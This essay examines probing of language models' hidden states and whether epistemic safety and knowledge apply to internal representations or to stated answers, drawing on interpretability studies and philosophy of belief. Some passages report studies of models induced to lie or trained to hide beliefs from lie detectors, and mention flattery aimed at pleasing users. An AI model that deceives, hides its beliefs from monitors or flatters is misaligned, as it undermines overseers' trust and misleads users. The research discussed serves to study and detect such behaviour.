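Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, raise the same worry about Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes on its hidden states identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7 percent. But even if the states stored just the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training and reconstruct the board from the moves.

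A probe can also memorise labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how easily this happens. Their probes read word vectors from ELMo, an early language model, and assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising the word and remembering its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

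| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large network learns random labels nearly as well, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about what the vectors encode. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the word is easier to recognise from the first layer. A researcher who chooses a layer by accuracy alone may therefore choose one where more of the accuracy comes from the probe's own learning.

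*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it one fixed label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that it is less clear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences, and truth is such a property.

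*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to hidden states from step-by-step reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a state into another run will recover the right answer. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC exceeded the control probes' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes were detecting more than position.

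Random labels would not expose the probe that adds 3 and 5, however, because it can't memorise a random label for every pair of numbers and so would have high selectivity. Sun and colleagues used a better check for that problem in their arithmetic study. They compared the layers where probes could read the two numbers with those where probes could read the sum. A probe is less likely to work out the answer itself when the answer is a fact. No calculation on the words "capital of Germany" yields Berlin, so a probe that succeeds on countries left out of its training must be getting the answer from the model, unless it is using cues such as how famous a city is.

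### What this model learned

To test whether information comes from a model's training, researchers can train the same kind of probe on a version of the model with random weights. Belinkov describes studies that did this and found that the probes still recovered a significant amount of information. Therefore, only the amount by which probes perform better on the trained model than on the random one is evidence of learning.

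Ashuach and colleagues ran a more demanding test, comparing three trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict, from the hidden state at the end of a question, whether a model would answer correctly. To predict Gemma's success, for example, they trained one probe on Gemma's own hidden states and others on the hidden states of other models given the same question.

On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states were not consistently better than another model's at predicting whether it would answer correctly. This is partly because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematics questions. Evidence in Llama's states that Llama will answer correctly is therefore also evidence that Gemma will.

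The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On facts, a model's own states now gave better predictions than the other model's did, for every model and dataset. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth, which is consistent with the signal arising as the model retrieves a fact. On mathematics, a model's own states still had no advantage, perhaps because a problem's difficulty lies in its structure, which any model's states can reflect.

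The advantage on facts is small. The reported figure of about 5 percent is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUC, so a rise from 0.500 to 0.525 counts as 5 percent. When Ashuach and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the three smaller models' gains in AUC were between 0.015 and 0.034. These gains and the corresponding percentages imply that the models' own states had AUCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, averaged over layers.

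Choosing questions on which the models differ also makes the other model's states worse predictors. A sign that Llama will succeed usually helps to predict Gemma's success, but on these questions it is a sign that Gemma will fail. The result is good evidence that each model's states contain some information specific to that model, but not that they contain much.

More than one model can learn the same fact. If Gemma and Llama have both learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, probes on their states may do equally well. So a probe may be reading something the model learned even if it does no better than a probe on another model's states. But there is no reason to think so if it does no better than a probe on the same model with random weights.

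### What the model uses

Researchers train the probe after the model, and the model's own task plays no part in the probe's training. As Belinkov points out, a successful probe therefore shows that the state correlates with a property, but not whether the property affects the model's predictions. In one experiment he describes, probes could learn to predict a property even though it never varied in the models' training data and so could not help with the task.

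*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares a probe to someone who forecasts stock prices using the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. When the uncle says a stock will rise, the forecaster predicts a fall. These forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them and buys stocks according to his own predictions.

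The example raises a difficulty for representation safety. If the uncle stayed wrong however the question was worded, the reversed forecasts would always be right, and they would pass the strict test even though every belief behind them was false. A probe trained on correct labels is in the forecaster's position, because it is trained to predict those labels whether or not they match what the model believes.

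A probe can also mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an experiment with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many separate features. The researchers ranked the features by how closely they aligned with a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output substantially more often than removing the same number of random features or of features that ranked high only for probe alignment. If a probe stays accurate when the wording changes, the features that only the probe relies on could be responsible.

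### Four criteria for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria that a representation must meet to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readout is mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know |
| Coherence | The readings are logically consistent, stay the same under rewording, and extend to combinations such as "A and B" |
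| Uniformity | The same readout works across different subjects |
| Use | The model tends to rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, when it computes its output |

One criterion for counting information in a hidden state as a belief is accuracy, because true beliefs should help explain why models perform well. Another is uniformity, partly because researchers can also apply a readout that works on every subject where nobody knows the right answer.

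A researcher can test whether a model uses a representation by editing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the researcher edits the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should stop recommending the umbrella. The expected change is often less clear, because an honest model and a deceptive one would act differently on the same belief.

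Coherence complicates the test for safety because it already requires readings to stay the same under rewording. If a state gives Berlin under half the wordings and Hamburg under the rest, the model arguably has no belief about the capital, not even an unsafe one. An unsafe belief requires a state that is consistent enough to count as a belief but still wrong in some nearby case. For example, the state might give Berlin under 18 of 20 wordings and a wrong answer under the other two. The criteria allow for this because coherence comes in degrees, but they set no cut-off for belief.

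### Probes that meet some criteria and fail others

In their earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt two methods for detecting what a model believes and tested them on LLaMA 30B. The first, from Azaria and Mitchell, trains a neural network on statements labelled true or false. The statements covered subjects such as animals and cities but included hardly any negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the accuracy of probes at three layers.

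| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on the originals and on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

These probes meet the accuracy criterion on the original statements but fail the coherence criterion. A probe that ignored "not" completely would get about 18 percent of the negations right, so these were partly ignoring it. These particular probes therefore do not read the model's beliefs, but its hidden states may still represent negation correctly, since Haller and colleagues' refitted probes handled negation well in a newer model.

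The second method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), from Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and trains a probe p to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term of the CCS loss penalises scores that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that gives both sentences 0.5. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, CCS probes reached a low loss but were only 50 to 57 percent accurate. At the last layer, they gave an average score of 0.968 to sentences without a negation and 0.035 to sentences with one. A pair with exactly those scores has a loss of about 0.001, so the probe is coherent in the sense that the loss measures, even though it has learned only to spot the word "not".

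Better training data may not fully solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and for these, being true largely coincides with being "commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". Coherence doesn't separate these properties from truth, because the probabilities that a statement does and doesn't have one of them also add up to 1. Tests on reworded questions don't help either, because rewording "Berlin is the capital of Germany" changes neither its truth nor how many people believe it. A probe for common belief would therefore be just as steady as a probe for truth.

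In role-play, what a speaker accepts can differ from what is true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. A related failure of uniformity occurred in Lampinen and colleagues' scripted conversation about chakras, where the probe's direction reversed for chakra questions but not for general science questions. Herrmann and Levinstein count a reversed direction as a different readout.

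It is still difficult to tell what larger models believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested them on 13 models trained to hide beliefs that he could verify from their written reasoning. The detectors based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the reasoning still worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification method favoured beliefs that appear in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

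### A fact that no later layer reads

Use is the criterion that matters most for representation safety. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one entry of the hidden state at layer 20 is +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, in all subjects and under all wordings, but every later layer multiplies that entry by zero. A probe that reads the entry is perfectly accurate, coherent and uniform, but the entry completely fails the use criterion because changing it from +1 to −1 has no effect on the output.

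This probe would also pass the strict test for representation safety on every statement, even if the model's answers were random. If passing were enough for safe belief, an encyclopedia would have safe beliefs too. An entry that the model never uses can't contribute to its answers, so the entry's reliability doesn't make those answers any less lucky.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines errors in which a model chose the wrong value from about 50 possibilities. In one setting, a linear probe on the final-layer state identified the right value in 73.9 percent of these errors, about 37 times the rate expected from guessing. The researchers call the right value "present but not used". But the model chose the right value about a quarter of the time in the same setting. If those successes depended on the same part of the state that the probe read, the model sometimes used the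 information.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar gap on yes/no questions about cause and effect. When the evidence in the prompt conflicted with common sense, a fixed probe was about 97 percent accurate and the model's answers about 50 percent. The researchers conclude that "the hidden state knows, the answer does not say so". The probe's accuracy alone doesn't justify "knows", because later computation in the model may not depend on what the probe found.

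Information can affect a model's output without changing the printed answer. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion covers any effect on the probabilities that the model outputs. In Villuri and colleagues' study, the model that always answered YES still tended to give valid conclusions a higher answer margin, so information about validity was affecting its scores. In their concealed regime, there would be no such sign that the model uses the information.

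The criterion requires only that the model tend to use the information, so it allows for occasional paraphrase flips. If later layers use Berlin under 19 of 20 wordings, it is reasonable to say that the model believes Berlin is the capital and once failed to say so. That description is hard to defend if they use Berlin under only one of the 20, even if the probe gives the same result under all of them.

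### Whether the model can report it

When a model prints "Berlin", it states a fact about Germany, not about its own hidden state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two kinds of experiment that seemed to show models reporting on their own states.

In one experiment, researchers added a vector for some concept to the hidden states of Anthropic's Claude models, and the models detected the interference more often than chance. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on three open-weight models but included trials in which they manipulated the prompt and left the hidden states alone. The models could not reliably tell changes to the prompt from changes to their hidden states, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual rather than inspecting their own states.

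In the second, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' hidden states. Classifiers that received only the input text did equally well. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that the meaning of the text no longer helped predict them, the models' performance fell closer to chance.

Singh and colleagues also argue that success in such experiments would not be enough to show introspection. Every answer a model gives depends on its hidden states, even when it is classifying a film review as positive or negative, and nobody calls that introspection. They reserve the word for a separate process that monitors the one producing the answer. To find such a process, researchers would need evidence about the model's internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour.

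The evidence that hidden states are reportable in this sense is therefore weak, but none of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria requires reportability. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, Llama could often confirm a right answer that it had failed to generate. It may not have been inspecting its own states, but the information affected its output under a different prompt, which is still evidence of use.

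### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Some philosophers deny that a belief has to be an identifiable internal state. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism as the view that to believe something is to have suitable dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. These can include dispositions to act, to form other mental states and, on some accounts, to have conscious experiences. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a closely related view, interpretationism, which holds that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is sufficiently complex and they best explain it. On this view, the system's internal states are not directly relevant.

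Both views agree with the use criterion that the entry no layer reads isn't a belief, because it makes no difference to anything the model does. The two views disagree about a model that acts as if Berlin is the capital in all circumstances but stores the fact differently for different wordings, so that no single readout works for all of them. The model would fail uniformity and the formal test for representation safety, but a dispositionalist could still say that it safely believes Berlin is the capital.

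Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations. They look inside models for the practical reason that models' behaviour is limited, whereas researchers have complete access to their internal states. Models' behaviour has since become richer. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents that divide a goal into steps, work across many files and revise plans that fail. They are cautious about attributing beliefs and desires to these agents, because users set the goals, each session starts with no memory of the last, and the agents' tendencies depend heavily on the prompt.

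Dispositions also cover more than assertions. An agent that printed Hamburg when asked for Germany's capital might still book a flight to Berlin for a user who wants to visit the German parliament. The dispositional view would count both the answer and the booking, which could conflict, so it does not automatically make assertion safety the right test.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider unstable output potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they sketch two replies. The first is that every session creates a new agent with its own beliefs. If the user had worded the question differently in a new session, another agent would have answered, so its error might not count against the safety of the first agent's belief. Safety would then be very easy to achieve, which is a strange result, as it is when someone describes the method as "completing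 this exact sentence".

The second reply is that a model may have stable beliefs and goals, such as pleasing the user, but not always say what it believes. That may explain flattery, but it is less convincing for ordinary paraphrase flips, since naming the wrong capital would not please the user.

Goldstein and Levinstein think it will be easier to settle whether models have beliefs if beliefs are internal representations, because researchers can inspect those. But they note that even on this view, it is doubtful whether a representation counts as a belief if it doesn't guide behaviour stably across prompts. Consistently decoding information from a model's hidden states is therefore not enough to show that the model believes it.

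### What a probe study has to show

To claim representation safety for a set of questions, a researcher would need four kinds of evidence.

| What to show | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The readout is steady | Fix the probe in advance, then check that it gives the right answer under every nearby wording, including those that the model answers wrongly |
| The answer comes from the model's training | Compare the probe with one trained on a random-weights version of the model and one that sees only the words of the question |
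| The probe tracks what the model takes to be true | Test it on negations, common misconceptions and role-play, where truth separates from properties that usually accompany it |
| The model uses the information | Edit the state along the probe's direction and check that the scores of the competing answers move as expected, and by more than after an equally large random edit |

The test of whether the model uses the information has to cover the reworded questions too. Suppose an edit towards Hamburg lowers Berlin's score by 2 points under the original wording but has no effect under the wording that produces the wrong answer. The model then uses the information only under the original wording, and a probe that gives the same result under both wordings would not reveal the difference. If the edit lowers Berlin's score under both wordings, the model is using the information even when it prints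 Hamburg, and something else that affects the scores must explain the error.

The studies by Gekhman, Haller, Shi and their colleagues each supply only part of this evidence. In Othello-GPT, researchers edited the board state that their probes had found, and the model's predicted moves changed as expected. This is strong evidence that the model uses this information, but it covers positions on a game board rather than facts that users ask about in different words.

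## The case for applying safety to the hidden state

Suppose a researcher had all four kinds of evidence for a question that a model sometimes answers wrongly. There is an argument that the model could then know the answer even when it prints a wrong one:

1. Safety is a condition on what someone believes, not on what she says.
2. A belief can persist when the believer fails to express it.
3. In some models, a belief-like hidden state encodes the right answer under every nearby wording of a question, including wordings that the model answers wrongly.
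4. Therefore, such a model can know the answer to a question that it answers wrongly.

The conclusion is only that the model *can* know, because safety is one of several requirements for knowledge. If the argument works, a changed answer to a paraphrased question does not by itself prove that the model lacks knowledge.

### Belief and speech

The versions of safety from Sosa, Williamson and Pritchard are all conditions on belief, and none of them mentions speech.

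Everyday cases support applying safety to the hidden state. A bribed witness saw the thief clearly but will name an innocent man however the lawyer phrases the question. Her assertions in all nearby cases are false, yet she knows who did it. A press officer reads out correct figures that he privately thinks are wrong. His assertions are reliably true, but he doesn't know the figures. Speech may also have to meet a safety standard, but that would be a rule about what people may say, not a condition on what they know.

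The first premise is hard to deny. It is easy to accept in the witness's case because her belief also shows in what she does, for example if she crosses the street to avoid the thief. With a language model, the main difficulty is identifying the belief, and the argument relies on the third premise for that.

### When the words go wrong

A passenger says "left" while pointing right, and protests if the driver turns left. We would take her to believe that the route went right, because her gesture and her protest both fit that belief.

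A paraphrase flip is only partly like this slip. The passenger would probably say "right" if the driver asked again in the same words, but a model that always outputs its highest-scoring token makes the same mistake every time it receives the same wording. If a passenger said "left" whenever a driver used a particular phrase, we would start to suspect that the phrase confused her about the route.

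The linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance applies to recurring errors. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of her language, and performance is her use of it, which also depends on memory and attention. Fluent speakers regularly lose track of long sentences and choose the wrong verb, but they still know the grammar. This supports the idea that people can know something even if they repeatedly fail to use it. However, it is doubtful that speakers *believe* the rules of their grammar, so the example may not involve belief.

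In the tip-of-the-tongue state, a person can't produce a word she knows. She can often report its meaning and first letter, as the psychologists Brown and McNeill described in 1966. Hearing its first sound often brings the word back. One explanation is that the meaning and the sound are both in memory, but the link between them is weak.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried the same kind of cue on 16 open models. They supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on three sets of English questions. They counted only answers of at least two tokens, so that the cue could not be the whole answer. A random first token made every model less accurate.

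The cue also reveals part of the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and the first token of its partner's answer. They chose pairs in which the model had given the two tokens about equal probability, and used only questions where the correct first token was not among the model's most probable ones. The four models they tested continued the correct token more confidently in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This is good evidence that models have some information about answers they don't produce, but a preference that weak cannot establish that a model knows any particular answer.

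Unlike a person with a word on the tip of her tongue, who realises that she hasn't found it, Llama-3.1 8B usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one. Searching through possible starts without access to the right answer therefore gained little.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap in larger models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the article's text leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when they didn't reason first.

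These figures support the premise that information can persist when a model fails to express it, but they don't show that a hidden state holds the right answer under every wording. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded in either of two contexts. For the fact to count as known, the model had to pass all four questions about it, two in each direction (what a band did, for example, and which band did it). Calderon and colleagues therefore reserve "knows" for something close to assertion safety, and they would say that a model that encodes Berlin but prints Hamburg under some wordings doesn't know the capital.

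### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

In 1966, the philosopher Colin Radford described a case that seems to separate knowledge from confidence. Jean is sure that he knows no English history. When asked for dates, including the year Queen Elizabeth I died, he answers many correctly but feels that he is guessing. Radford concluded that Jean knew that Elizabeth died in 1603 but did not believe it. He later used the slogan "He remembers, so he knows" to defend the claim that Jean knew.

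Jean is an imperfect analogy for a model that prints Hamburg. He gives the right date without conviction, whereas the model gives the wrong city and may show no doubt. His case shows at most that a person can know something without feeling sure of it, which leaves open whether someone can know the answer to a question and still answer it wrongly.

Radford's own verdict, that Jean knows the date without believing it, is also awkward for representation safety. If Radford is right, knowledge doesn't require belief, and a condition on beliefs can't explain what makes Jean's answer knowledge. A defender of the argument would do better to say that Jean does have the belief.

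Many people side with Radford. *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel 2010) describes a student, Kate, who has memorised the date, panics when the teacher says that one minute remains, and writes "1603" as a guess. Of 30 people asked whether she knew the date, 87 percent said yes, but of another 30 asked whether she believed it, only 37 percent said yes. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that knowledge is a capacity to get something right, while belief is a tendency to use the information consistently. On that account, a model that could produce Berlin but often didn't might know the capital without believing it, and philosophers would have to restate safety as a condition on capacities.

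Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, reply that "believe" has two senses. An occurrent belief is one that a person is consciously endorsing, and a dispositional belief is information available to the person's mind. Only the dispositional sense matters for knowledge, since people know that 7 + 5 = 12 even while asleep. Kate has this kind of belief, but her panic masks it, much as careful packaging stops a fragile glass from shattering when it is struck.

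Rose and Schaffer repeated the survey, asking each person both questions, and again about half said that Kate knew but didn't believe. When the question explained that believing could mean holding information in mind without being able to access it, 61 percent said that she both knew and believed, though that explanation comes close to supplying the answer. In a subtler version, they kept the original question but first asked about Dave, a classmate who had studied just as much and was sleeping through the exam. The most common response, from 47 percent, was then that Kate both knew and believed. So people seem to use "believe" in a sense that fits Kate, though they need some prompting.

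Rose and Schaffer give three reasons for crediting Kate with a belief: the date is stored in her memory, it guides her correct guess, and her panic explains why she can't recall it normally. The second reason doesn't apply to a model that prints Hamburg, because whatever it had stored about Berlin did not determine its answer. The defender has to rely on storage and on finding a counterpart to Kate's panic in the model.

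A control version of the survey, in which Kate writes the wrong answer, "1613", is closer to the model's situation. Only 27 percent of respondents said that she believed it. People evidently don't assume that every answer expresses a belief, which helps the case for representation safety because the model may answer "Hamburg" without believing it. But the argument also requires that the model still knows the right answer, and denying that Kate believes 1613 doesn't imply that she still knows it was 1603.

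### Stored information that nobody believes

The experiments on rewording only partly support the third premise. Even if a probe's output never changed with rewording, the information it detects need not be a belief, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) and *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) point out.

The fullest version of this objection is older than language models. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that minds contain many "subdoxastic" states, which carry information and help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. For example, a speaker can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, perhaps because her mind stores the rule it breaks, but she can't state the rule. Stich's second example is depth perception. In experiments by Julesz, each eye saw the same pattern of random dots, except that one section was shifted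 sideways for one eye. People saw that section as nearer or farther away, but didn't know that their visual systems were comparing the positions of dots.

Stich thinks that two features of beliefs are missing here. The first is access. A normal, cooperative adult who believes something will generally say so when asked, and can become conscious of it. The second is inferential integration. A belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule is part of English grammar, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believes that the rule is part of the grammar, she will probably conclude that he is. If her mind merely stores the rule, as every English speaker's does, she won't conclude this.

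According to this objection, a model could use the information without believing it. People constantly use their stored grammar, but Stich denies that they believe it. A researcher might edit the direction a probe reads and find that the model's score for "Berlin" changes as expected. On Stich's view, the edited state could still be subdoxastic, because it might only influence which word comes next in sentences of a certain kind.

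The researcher could test for integration by asking the model unrelated questions that depend on the information. She might tell the model that a conference will take place in Germany's capital and that a hotel costs 90 euros in Berlin and 140 in Hamburg, then ask what a hotel for the conference will cost. Other prompts could ask which river runs through the conference city or which train to take there. If editing the same state changed all these answers, the information would be integrated in something like Stich's sense. If the edit changed only how the model completes one kind of sentence, the information would be more like the comparison of dots, which can lead to judgements about depth but to little else.

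Follow-up questions are harder to interpret. Stich says that asking a woman her mother's maiden name brings to mind a belief she already had. He contrasts this with an experiment by Hess, in which men found a woman more attractive in a photograph retouched to enlarge her pupils, without noticing the change. Asking them about the pupils might have led them to notice, but Stich thinks they would then have formed a new belief. If a model prints Hamburg and corrects itself to Berlin when the user asks it to think again, it could be recalling a belief it already had or forming a new one. The same is true of the facts that Calderon and colleagues' models recalled only after reasoning.

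The best reply to the objection uses Stich's own concession that we might count an apparently subdoxastic state as a belief if some mechanism were actively blocking access to it. He judges access under normal conditions, with nothing blocking it, partly to make room for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis. A model that normally says Berlin, and fails only where an identifiable component suppresses the answer, could meet this condition. The component would also correspond to Kate's panic.

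This reply needs evidence of a block, and a wrong answer alone doesn't provide it. Removing the suspected component should restore the right answer to many questions. The late layers that lowered the scores of correct letter counts in Datta and colleagues' experiments are reasonable candidates. Venkatesh's counting experiment doesn't provide the needed evidence, because neutralising the late block did not reliably restore the right number. The reply also doesn't apply to a model that never reports the information under any wording, because Stich is much more reluctant to accept beliefs that by nature can't be reported.

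Even with a block, the state would still have to be integrated, and Stich's idea of access includes conscious awareness as well as saying what one believes. Anyone who requires awareness will reject the argument unless models are conscious. A defender can drop that requirement and keep the tests of report and inference, but that leaves a weaker notion of belief than Stich's.

The demand for integration is also a problem for treating the assertion as the belief. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, which discusses people whose words and conduct conflict, argues that verbal states are less sophisticated than they appear and non-verbal states are more sophisticated than they appear, so both are equally good candidates for belief. Models' assertions can be poorly integrated too. A model that names the venue where Oasis played its first gig may be unable to name the band that played its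 first gig at that venue.

### One route or two

Safety compares only beliefs formed by the same method. So Nozick's grandmother knows that her grandson is well by looking at him, even though her family could have misled her if he had been ill.

The same restriction applies to successes. Someone who believes a liar might have been right if she had looked for herself, but that doesn't make her actual belief any safer. Likewise, if a model reaches the answer "Berlin" by one method under wording A and by another under wording B, its success under A doesn't make the belief it forms under B any safer.

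Two hypothetical models, one-route and two-route, each have a probe that reads a capital city from the hidden state. Under wording A, both models use a stored association between the country and its capital. Under wording B, the one-route model uses the same association, but the two-route model picks the country's best-known city. The readings below are invented.

| Country | Wording A, both models | Wording B, one-route model | Wording B, two-route model |
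|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |
| France | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Australia | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |
| Turkey | Ankara | Ankara | Istanbul |

On the question about Germany, both models satisfy representation safety under A and B, and no test limited to wordings of that question would tell them apart by their readings. The difference appears when the questions are about other countries. Whether the errors about Sydney and Istanbul count against the belief about Germany depends on the version of safety. Under one of Williamson's formulations, a person who knows something must also avoid error about similar propositions that she believes on a similar basis, so they probably would count. If only answers to the same question matter, they would not, because Berlin could not easily have failed to be Germany's best-known city.

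Now suppose that both models print Hamburg under wording B. The argument for representation safety applies directly to the one-route model, because the same stored association supplies Berlin under both wordings and something later in the computation prevents the model from printing it under wording B. The two-route model's success under wording A shows that it can recall the capital when the question takes that form. Under wording B, however, its hidden state contains only a guess that happens to be right. Saying that the model knows the answer under wording B would treat this guess as if it were as reliable as the recall.

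A defender can answer that a single belief often has several bases. Someone may have learned Germany's capital at school and also heard it on the news, and different questions may remind her of different sources, but she still has one belief about the capital. Some difference in route is unavoidable because the model has to process different words. Whether the model has a single belief depends on whether the routes lead to the same stored information or produce the answer independently.

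A researcher could check whether the two wordings use the same route by damaging the association. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probe's score for Berlin minus its score for Hamburg is 2.0 under wording A and 1.7 under wording B. After the damage, the score under A falls to −0.5. In the one-route model, the score under B also falls, perhaps to −0.6, because it depends on the same association. In the two-route model, it stays at 1.7. It is still hard to decide how similar two routes must be to count as one method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Williamson distinguishes methods so finely that inferring from a wedding ring that someone is married is one method if the person reliably wears the ring and another if they don't. By that standard, the association and the best-known-city rule are clearly different methods, even though the model can't identify which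 one it is using.

There is evidence that the signals probes read arise in different ways. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 12 models to detect whether a model's answer was correct. They then blocked the connections that carry information from the key words of the question to later positions, which changed the probe's verdict on some answers but not others. That split alone proves little, since any intervention will change some verdicts and not others, but it also predicted the results of further tests. When the researchers removed the question entirely, the probe's scores shifted substantially for the answers whose verdicts had changed and hardly moved for the rest.

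Verdicts that did not depend on the question were more common for obscure subjects and for questions the models tended to get wrong. Luo and colleagues infer that a model uses the link between question and answer when it has the relevant knowledge, and that otherwise the signal comes from patterns in the answer itself.

The study compared different questions, not different wordings of one question, so it doesn't show how often rewording changes the route. It does show another way a probe can look steady. If the probe's verdict on "Berlin" comes from the answer alone, neither rewording the question nor changing its meaning will affect the verdict much. Luo and colleagues tested this by replacing key words in questions the models had answered correctly, such as the country's name in a question about its capital. The probe changed its verdict much less often when the original verdict had not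 depended on the question. A probe that still marks "Berlin" as correct after "Germany" becomes "Australia" is like Russell's stopped clock, and its steadiness under rewording is no evidence of a safe belief.

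## The case for applying safety to the assertion

Someone who asks a model for the capital of Germany usually has no probe and can't tell how the model reached its answer. She sees "Berlin" or "Hamburg" and decides whether to believe it. Two arguments for applying safety to the assertion start from her position, one based on why people have a concept of knowledge and the other on the rules for making assertions.

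### Finding a good informant

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, Craig (1990) asked what people need the concept of knowledge for. He imagined a small community whose members depend on each other for information. If a villager wants to find out whether a tiger is coming, someone at the top of a tree may be able to tell her. Craig proposed that such a community needs a way to pick out good informants, and that this need explains the core of our concept of knowledge.

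As Kusch and McKenna (2018) explain in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, a typical good informant on Craig's account is honest and as likely to be right as the inquirer needs. The inquirer can also reach and understand the informant, come to believe her, and recognise her as a good informant. These features aren't strict requirements, because the concept is still useful when some are missing. But a model that encodes Berlin and prints Hamburg does badly on most of them. The user can't read its hidden state and gets the wrong city from its output.

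An informant who suits one inquirer may not suit another. Craig suggests that people therefore developed a more demanding concept as they began to recommend informants to each other. This process ends with an informant who is "acceptable even to a very demanding inquirer", and such an inquirer would not accept someone who was right by luck.

Craig was writing about people, but his reasoning extends to paraphrases because different users word the same question differently. If a model answers Berlin to one user and Hamburg to another, it is a good informant only for the first user. We could recommend it to everyone only if it gave the right answer under any wording they might easily use, which is what strict assertion safety requires.

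However, Craig thinks the same process also loosened the link between knowledge and informing. People working in groups stopped caring whether each of them could get the information personally, and began to speak of knowledge even when nobody was asking for information. That is why we can say the bribed witness knows who the thief was, although she is a bad informant.

Kusch and McKenna discuss a similar objection from Mikkel Gerken. If two friends are discussing history and one says that Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth orbits the sun, neither is looking for an informant about astronomy. Kusch and McKenna reply that the concept of knowledge could have arisen from the need for informants without serving that need every time someone uses it. They also allow that the concept may have several basic functions.

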